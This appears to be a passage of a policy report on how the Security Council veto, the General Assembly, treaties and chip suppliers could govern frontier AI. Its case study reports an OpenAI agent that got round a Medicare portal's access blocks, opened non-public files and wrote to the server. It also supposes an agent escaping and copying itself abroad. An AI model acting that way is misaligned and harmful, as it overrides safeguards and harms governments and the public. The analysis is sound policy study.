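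The reverse veto restored the old sanctions but did not help the Council add new ones. Russia and China could still veto those, which is why observers saw the IAEA's referral of Iran in September 2026 as largely symbolic, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* (2026). A better design would also protect monitoring. The original resolution could keep a monitoring panel in place until the Council voted to close it, and let the Secretary-General appoint the experts without members' approval.

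### Whether a permanent member would accept it for its own laboratories

Russia and China accepted the rule in 2015 because it applied to Iran and lasted only ten years. They risked losing business with Iran and some diplomatic standing if the sanctions returned, but the rule did not threaten their own nuclear programmes.

For AI, the Council might agree on restrictions, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to a government that broke its promises, and suspend them as long as that government made its developers follow agreed safety rules. If China then accused the United States of breaking those rules, the Council would vote on whether to keep the restrictions suspended. A Chinese veto would bring them back even if the United States voted yes, and the United States could not use its own veto at that stage to prevent this.

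The United States could still veto the original resolution, and would have little reason to give the other permanent members this power over its companies. In 2025 Britain's representative argued that a participant could start the process simply by giving notice of what it believed to be a serious breach. A similar rule for AI would let China or Russia threaten American developers over a disputed safety test. China would have the same worry about the United States.

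A narrower bargain is easier to imagine. The United States and China might agree that only they could start the process against each other, that technical experts must first provide evidence, and that the measures would only cut off access to shared information or certain imports. Each would then have similar leverage over the other. They would probably accept such a rule only if both already feared an uncontrolled race more than false accusations. A government that later changed its mind could ignore the restored measures and veto any further action.

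### Uniting for Peace

The Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council when North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, which allowed the Council to recommend military help for the South. The Soviet Union returned in August and began blocking further action, so the United States wanted another route. On 3 November, the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, adopted Resolution 377, known as Uniting for Peace, by 52 votes to 5, with two abstentions.

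Under Resolution 377, the General Assembly can act when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. If the Assembly is not already sitting, nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency special session, which can meet within 24 hours of the request. The Council's decision to call one is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures, but it can recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, so it could not recommend force against a dangerous AI system that was only a threat to the peace.

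In May 1951, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, the Assembly recommended that every country stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to the People's Republic of China, which did not yet have a seat at the UN. Many Western governments applied restrictions they had already planned or adopted, while the Soviet Union continued to supply China. The Assembly could similarly recommend that governments stop selling chips to a country whose developers endangered others.

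### Suez, Hungary and Ukraine

The first two emergency special sessions began within days of each other in 1956, after the vetoes over Suez and Hungary. Britain and France voted against referring the Suez crisis to the Assembly but could not block the referral. On 2 November the Assembly voted 64 to 5, with 6 abstentions, to call for a ceasefire. It then created the UN Emergency Force, the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, to supervise the ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign troops.

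The UN force could operate only in countries that consented to it. Egypt admitted it, but Israel refused to have it on Israeli territory. When Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967, the troops left, and war broke out within weeks. The Soviet Union would not pay for the force, although the International Court of Justice held in 1962 that the force's costs were proper UN expenses. In the same opinion, the court said that only the Security Council could order coercive action.

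The Assembly called on the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops from Hungary and asked for access for UN observers. The troops stayed, and the new Hungarian government kept the observers out. The Assembly had used the same procedure in both crises, but only Britain and France depended on a country willing to put heavy pressure on them.

The Council used the procedure several more times up to 1982, and then not again until 27 February 2022. Eleven members voted to send Russia's invasion of Ukraine to the Assembly, Russia voted against, and three abstained. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. The demand was not binding, and Russia continued the war.

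The session still had some practical results. The Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council that April. In November it recommended an international register of damage caused by the war, and European governments set one up the following year. Countries harmed by an AI system might use a similar register to document their losses, even though nobody could force the developer's government to pay.

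### Recommendations, obligations and debates after a veto

The Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN's own affairs, such as its budget, so it could create and pay for an office to investigate AI accidents. In December 2016, after Russian vetoes over Syria, it created a body to collect evidence of war crimes there. For years the investigators could not work inside Syria, but they gathered testimony and documents elsewhere and helped prosecutors in several countries. An AI investigation could likewise examine damaged computers in other countries, but it would need a warrant or government consent to enter an American or Chinese laboratory.

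An Assembly recommendation can still change what other governments do. The European Union might use one to justify restricting a developer's services in its market. European law, not the Assembly, would make those restrictions binding on companies operating there, and governments that disagreed with the recommendation could keep buying the developer's services.

In April 2022 the Assembly adopted a separate rule by consensus, after negotiations led by Liechtenstein. The Assembly's president must hold a debate within ten working days of any veto in the Council, unless the Assembly is already discussing the same situation in an emergency special session. The permanent member that cast the veto speaks first. The United States, Britain and France co-sponsored the rule. The Assembly first used it that June, after China and Russia vetoed sanctions on North Korea.

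The debate after the Iran panel veto shows how little this rule requires. Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the Assembly that the sanctions remained "fully in force" and bound every UN member, but acknowledged that the panel would stop operating, according to Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Governments can propose a resolution at such a debate, but the rule does not oblige them to vote. If the United States vetoed an AI inspection, it would have to hear other countries' complaints, but it would not have to change or explain its vote.

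### A superintelligence agreement outside the UN

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers AI an extinction risk, has published a much more ambitious proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI capable of destroying humanity until developers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues include commentary and precedents with the draft text, and call its numbers best guesses.

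The treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ (a million billion billion) basic arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times as many. Training that used more than a hundredth of the limit would require advance approval. Governments would have to move every group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors to monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

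An Executive Council, at first with only the United States and China as members, would govern the treaty. It would make all its active decisions by consensus, so either country could block them. Each could also veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The head of that body could urgently tighten some limits, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them.

These vetoes would have different effects depending on the decision:

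| Decision | What is needed | Effect of an American or Chinese refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing a training run between the two limits | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site | The run cannot start |
| Amending the treaty | Consensus of the Executive Council | The existing text stays in force |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Consensus of the Executive Council | No inspection |
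| Finding a violation or calling for sanctions | A decision by the Executive Council | No finding and no call for sanctions |

In the first two rows, the treaty works like a reverse veto, because refusal keeps the restriction in place. A Chinese inspector could stop an American company from training a medium-sized model, and neither government could relax the treaty alone. In the last two rows, refusal protects the accused. The draft does not require the United States or China to recuse itself when it is the country under suspicion. If the council approved an inspection, the host would have to give access within 24 hours but would have a say in who the inspectors were.

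A treaty between two powers can also fail without a formal violation. New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and its joint commission made decisions by consensus. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. The United States could not outvote Russia and responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty expired in February 2026.

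### Enforcement by individual countries

The MIRI draft would let members act without the Executive Council's prior approval in one case. A member with credible evidence that another country was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", such as cyber sabotage, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Outside an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, and other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

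Scher and colleagues base these actions on self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. That is legally doubtful, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject using force against a threat that might materialise only later. A treaty also cannot remove the Charter's protection from a country that never joined it. Scher and colleagues want the threat of force to be explicit so that it deters violations and the treaty can limit abuse. But an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and smaller countries would be unlikely to attempt one.

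A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. If the United States refused to comply, other members would again have to choose between economic pressure, force and letting it leave. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty, and proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

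### Countries that supply the chip industry

Several countries without a veto supply things that frontier AI developers need, so they can apply pressure without a treaty or a UN vote. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines depend on German optics. Japan makes many of the specialised chemicals and tools that chip factories use. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory those chips use.

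These countries' controls can do serious damage. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In 2020 Taiwan's leading chipmaker, TSMC, stopped supplying the Chinese company Huawei, whose smartphone business then collapsed. But the United States had pressed the Dutch government to act, and American rules on foreign products made with American technology had forced TSMC's decision. Huawei returned in 2023 with a phone that used a fairly advanced Chinese-made chip. The controls had set it back several years but had not put it out of business.

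Using the same leverage against the United States would be much harder. ASML makes important parts of its machines' light sources in California, and chip factories everywhere use American equipment and design software. TSMC earns well over half of its revenue from North American customers. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also rely on American military support. If one of them cut off American AI companies, Washington could withhold parts, raise tariffs or cast doubt on its own security commitments.

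A supplier may also face retaliation from China. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries soon feared shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes simple chips, so the dispute also showed that a supplier can cause disruption without the most advanced technology.

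The suppliers would have more leverage by acting together. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all refused to serve developers that ignored a common safety standard, those developers would have no single replacement to turn to. An Assembly recommendation could give the suppliers political cover. But each would lose sales and be tempted to let the others bear the cost. Their restrictions would also work slowly, because developers could keep using the chips and models they already had.

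The table compares the four designs. Supplier pressure appears with agreements outside the UN because it would work best if several governments coordinated it.

| Design | How it avoids the veto | Record | If the United States or China refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No veto over punishment | UN commission approved it in 1946; Soviet Union vetoed it in the Council in 1948 | It could stay out of the treaty; if it had joined, others could vote to punish it but might have to use force |
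| Reverse veto | Measures return unless the Council votes to stop them | Restored sanctions on Iran in 2025, but Russia and China reject the result | It could veto the original resolution; if it had accepted one, it could not stop the measures returning but could defy them and veto new ones |
| General Assembly | No country has a veto | Helped end the Suez invasion; did not end the Soviet or Russian occupations | The Assembly could recommend sanctions and collect evidence, but could not compel it |
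| Agreement outside the UN | Members accept limits by treaty; individual countries can act alone | No government has adopted the MIRI draft; export controls slowed Huawei | It could stay out or block inspections; suppliers could slow it at a high cost to themselves, and force would risk war |

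## Where frontier AI is located and whose consent would count

Dutch and Taiwanese factories give their governments some influence over frontier AI, because developers need what those factories make. Other governments might gain influence if part of the AI itself were on their territory. The threats from Ebola and Iran's centrifuges each arose in an identifiable place, where governments would have to act against them. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone could invite the UN to the places where people were catching Ebola, and the Council knew that Iran's centrifuges were in Iran.

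An AI system can be in several countries at once. A company in California might run its model on chips in Abu Dhabi, a thief might keep a copy of the weights in Brazil, and the model might damage computers in Australia. The claim that frontier AI is located only in the permanent members therefore has to be tested separately for the developer, the compute, the weights and the harm. If it were true of all four, no other government could invite international action against the danger, and the Council would have nobody to coerce except members with a veto.

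### The geography of compute

The developer's home government has authority over its headquarters, senior staff and internal records. For most leading developers, that means the United States or China. The chips a developer uses may belong to another company. The research institute Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on large cloud companies for their computing power.

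| Measure | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI computing clusters on American soil | May 2025 | Almost three quarters of the world total |
| Frontier AI compute by country | 2025–26 | United States 75%, China 15%, European Union under 5%, others 5% |
| AI compute owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | End of 2025 | 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024 |

The first estimate comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. The second comes from MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart that cites Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve. The two may rest on the same data, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Epoch AI's own figure, in the last row, measures ownership. It includes chips that the five American companies keep abroad but leaves out other American owners, such as xAI. Epoch AI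 also warns that its data do not capture every chip.

By MUFG's figures, less than a tenth of frontier compute is outside the five permanent members, because the compute outside the United States and China includes what is in France, Britain and Russia. The share outside the five could grow. Carnegie considers the American lead fragile because limited power supplies, permits and local opposition are holding back construction, while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

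The largest Gulf project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In November 2025 xAI and Humain, a company backed by the Saudi state, announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. The same month, the US government allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions.

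Chinese companies also use chips abroad, notably in Malaysia. Other chips pass illegally through Malaysia to China. Trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of such smuggling, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so official sales records probably understate China's share.

### What a host government can and cannot permit

A government can admit foreign inspectors, police or soldiers to its territory. Its consent makes lawful what would otherwise violate its sovereignty, as the UN's International Law Commission set out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The visitors may do only what the government agreed to, and it can withdraw its consent, as Egypt did in 1967 when it sent the UN force away.

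No government can waive another country's rights. The United Arab Emirates could admit inspectors to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but not to the owner's offices in Seattle. It could also let a developer run a risky experiment in Abu Dhabi, but that would not count as Oman's consent to the danger.

Countries also have a duty to prevent serious harm to others from their territory. The leading case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than forty sailors died. Britain went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution that blamed Albania. The Council then recommended that the two countries take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. In 1949 the court held that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned the ships. It based this duty to warn partly on the rule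 that no country may knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other countries.

The court also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. A country harmed by an AI agent would likewise struggle to justify breaking into the developer's computers to find out what had happened.

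The Trail Smelter case is closer to AI because the harm came from a private company. Fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible. It ruled that no country may let its territory be the source of fumes that injure another, if the harm is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. The tribunal also ordered limits on the smelter's emissions and instruments to measure them.

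Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computers. Australia has argued since at least 2017 that a country with authority over computers on its territory is responsible for keeping people from using them against others. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to treat this as a general legal obligation. Both countries accept a weaker, voluntary version that UN experts agreed on in 2015.

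A country with a good claim could take it to the International Court of Justice only if both governments had accepted the court's authority. The United States announced in 1985 that it was withdrawing its general acceptance, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Australia could therefore sue either of them in the court only with that government's agreement or under a treaty that allows such a case.

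### Refusing consent and casting a veto

A host without a veto that refuses consent makes action harder, while a host with a veto that refuses can prevent the decision.

| Host government | If it consents | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | Help or inspections can start without a binding decision, as in West Africa | The Council can still impose duties and sanctions, but inspectors may not get in, as in North Korea |
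| Veto | Visitors can come on terms the host negotiates, as the WHO's team did in Wuhan | It can defeat any binding decision, leaving other governments to act on their own |

North Korea breaks international law when it keeps inspectors out, and every UN member has a duty to apply the sanctions against it. But if the United States vetoed the inspection of an American laboratory, there would be no Council decision for it to defy, and other countries would have no new duties.

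A permanent member's vote also does not settle whether it will consent to inspections. China might abstain on a resolution ordering inspections, allowing the resolution to pass and bind China, and then turn the inspectors away. The United States might veto compulsory inspections and then invite experts of its own choosing. Those experts would have access, but the United States could end the visit at any time.

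### An American data centre in a consenting country

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and the Emirati government invites a UN team to inspect it after an accident. The Council doesn't have to vote, so the United States cannot use its veto to block the inspection. Emirati officials can open the building, count the chips, question the staff and, if necessary, cut off the power.

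The team might still learn little about the cause, because the company could keep its encryption keys and its most detailed records in the United States, where Emirati officials cannot compel its engineers to hand them over. By contrast, the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a warrant require an American provider to produce data it controls, even data stored abroad. Washington could also punish the Emirates for the invitation by withholding licences for more chips.

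Moving compute to the Gulf adds a government that can consent to inspections. But if the United Arab Emirates refused to admit the inspectors and other countries asked the Security Council to force it to, the United States could still use its veto.

A host state can also agree to give up its right to let others into a data centre. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that bars Luxembourg's officials from entering without Estonian permission. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would allow foreign governments and companies to run data centres there under foreign law. If an American data centre abroad received the same protection as Estonia's, outsiders could not enter on the host's invitation alone.

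### A model copied worldwide

In a second case, a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, and people in a hundred countries download them. Months later, researchers discover that the model gives dangerous help with attacks on hospitals. China can order the company to withdraw the files, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

When a Chinese model has been copied to other countries, consent is divided among all the governments with copies on their territory. Each can order local data centres to delete the model or stop running it, without asking China or the Council. For instance, American cloud companies began offering DeepSeek's R1 model within days of its release in January 2025, and the US government has authority over the copies in their American data centres. China could veto a Council resolution requiring every country to delete the model, but the veto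 would not stop any country from deleting it.

A model is much harder to contain than Ebola, because anyone with a single surviving copy can make any number of others. Large models need expensive hardware, but one server is enough to run R1. Its 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Even the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would leave existing models in use, and it would let people keep such a server outside monitored sites because the server falls below the treaty's limit on chips.

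Since January 2026, published models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Council took a hundred days to respond to Guterres's appeal for a ceasefire during COVID-19. At that speed, a resolution restricting a dangerous new capability might pass only a few weeks before a published model had it too.

Worldwide copying also has security benefits. The Indian Express reported that Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A worldwide deletion order could leave defenders who comply without such models while attackers keep their copies.

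### The OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent caused harm in Australia, which did not build it and has no Security Council veto. An OpenAI research team had asked the agent, an internal model, to look into public spending on medicine. After a government portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, repeatedly blocked its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks and opened non-public files, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). It also wrote files to the server.

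The portal held aggregated statistics rather than patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also described the agent's contacts with three other government sites as normal. But documents the government released in November show that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

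The same documents show that word of the breach was slow to reach the Australian government. The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

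Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September, the day of the Council's meeting on frontier AI. He had complained directly to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He also set up a taskforce, and Australia's cyber intelligence agency helped with a forensic investigation. According to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*, he would not say whether he had raised the matter with Donald Trump when they met.

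Albanese also raised the breach in his speech to the General Assembly. Two days before the announcement, Australia had joined more than twenty other countries in calling for control of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026).

Australia could have gone to the Security Council without being a Council member, because Article 35 of the Charter lets any UN member bring a dispute or dangerous situation to the Council's attention. Neither Australia nor any other country on its behalf appears to have asked the Council to act. The small amount of harm is probably enough to explain this. Australia is also a close American ally, and the United States could have vetoed any measure against OpenAI. On the same trip, Albanese launched a campaign for an elected Council seat in 2029 and 2030, according to the website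 that published the Prime Minister of Australia's *Climate Week Keynote Address* (2026).

Australia would also have had trouble blaming the United States under the Corfu Channel and Trail Smelter rulings, because the harm was slight and there is no public evidence that the US government knew about the agent's activity in June. After the attack on Hugging Face became public in July, the US government could less easily claim not to know about the general danger. AI agents later turned out to have entered American government sites too, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). The US government was therefore also a victim, but it had direct authority over the developer.

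Australia could examine its own server without anyone's consent, but its security systems had missed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would look into why. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council was designed for identifiable actors and attributable conduct. In this case, the government depended on OpenAI's own disclosure to identify who was responsible.

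Australia responded mainly through national measures. In November the government accepted eighteen recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't report security incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Ministers are also considering making it a crime for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Australian police had not opened an investigation of OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

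These laws could require developers to give access to their models as a condition of doing business in Australia. A company that values the market might agree to checks that Australia could not force on a laboratory in San Francisco. But the government has a reason not to demand too much, because it also wants these companies to build data centres in Australia, as HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* explains.

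### A request for help from Washington or Beijing

The three presidents who asked for a UN resolution on Ebola in 2014 needed doctors, laboratories and money. The United States and China have far more AI expertise than any UN agency, so neither is likely to ask for help inside its own AI labs. They would be more likely to need help abroad, for example if an AI agent escaped and copied itself to servers in dozens of countries.

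An American president might then ask other governments to find and disconnect the copies, preserve records and warn hospitals and power companies. The president might also urge them not to ban American AI services altogether, much as the West African presidents wanted other countries to keep flights and shipping open. The Council could declare a threat to the peace and call on every country to cooperate, as it did over Ebola. It would probably leave the laboratory's own conduct to American investigators.

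Beijing could make a similar request. It would probably want to choose any foreign experts and set the terms of their visit.

Russia has twice had to decide whether to accept foreign help that could expose military secrets. When the submarine Kursk sank in August 2000, Russia waited four days before accepting British and Norwegian help. By the time Norwegian divers opened the rear escape hatch five days later, all 118 men aboard were dead. In 2005 Russia asked for help much sooner when a small submarine became trapped off Kamchatka, and a British remote-controlled vehicle freed it with all seven crew alive. Russia chose its rescuers both times, and neither operation needed a Security Council decision.

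A government that asked for help with AI would have to admit that one of its leading companies had lost control of a system. Rivals could exploit the admission, and victims could cite it in court. Trump, who opposes international control of AI, might still ask for help with a severe accident, but probably late and for a narrow purpose.

### What an inspection would reveal

Some checks would expose very little confidential information. Satellite images and building permits already show the size of large data centres, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses them to track construction and power use. Inspectors inside a data centre could count chips and check whether a large training run was under way, but they would also see how the company arranges its hardware, which a competitor might want to copy.

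To explain an accident, inspectors would need to know what the agent did, how the company had tested it and when managers learned of the problem. The records that show this could also contain customers' data and details of training methods. If the model had found unpatched weaknesses in widely used software, an inspector's notes could help an intelligence service attack other countries. The model's weights are even more sensitive, because someone could copy them and nothing would appear to be missing.

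Inspectors might also come across military work. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A thorough test of a company's most capable model could reveal what the armed forces can do with it. China would have similar worries about developers that supply its military.

These fears have some basis in the Council's history. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips. They accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the need for visits.

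The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial solution called managed access. During an inspection at short notice, the host may cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms inspectors enter, but must try to address their concerns in another way. An AI laboratory could similarly let inspectors question a model on the company's own computers without allowing them to copy it. This could show whether the model still behaved dangerously, but would give less assurance that the company had presented the right model or kept all its records.

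### How far the claim holds for each place

| Place | Whose consent would count | Is there a locus outside the permanent members? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its home government | Rarely at the frontier; developers in Canada, the Emirates and South Korea are smaller |
| Compute | The government where the chips are, and in practice often the owner's government too | Yes, but for less than a tenth of the total on current estimates |
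| Weights | Every government with a copy on its territory | Seldom for closed models unless someone steals them or the company runs them abroad; almost everywhere for published ones |
| Harm | The government of the affected country, for measures on its own territory | Yes, potentially anywhere |

The claim that frontier AI is located in the permanent members is strongest for the developers and weakest for the harm, which can occur in other countries. Those countries have little control over the danger, because they can repair their computers and restrict a company's business but cannot change how it trains its models. Published weights can be held in many countries, so if one government refuses consent, a usable copy can remain there.

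The location of compute could do the most to change whose consent counts in the next few years. If American companies train their best models in the Gulf, governments there, which have no veto, will be able to inspect or shut down some frontier AI training on their own territory. How much they can do will depend on the contracts and export licences they accept now, including any terms that bar their officials from the data centres.
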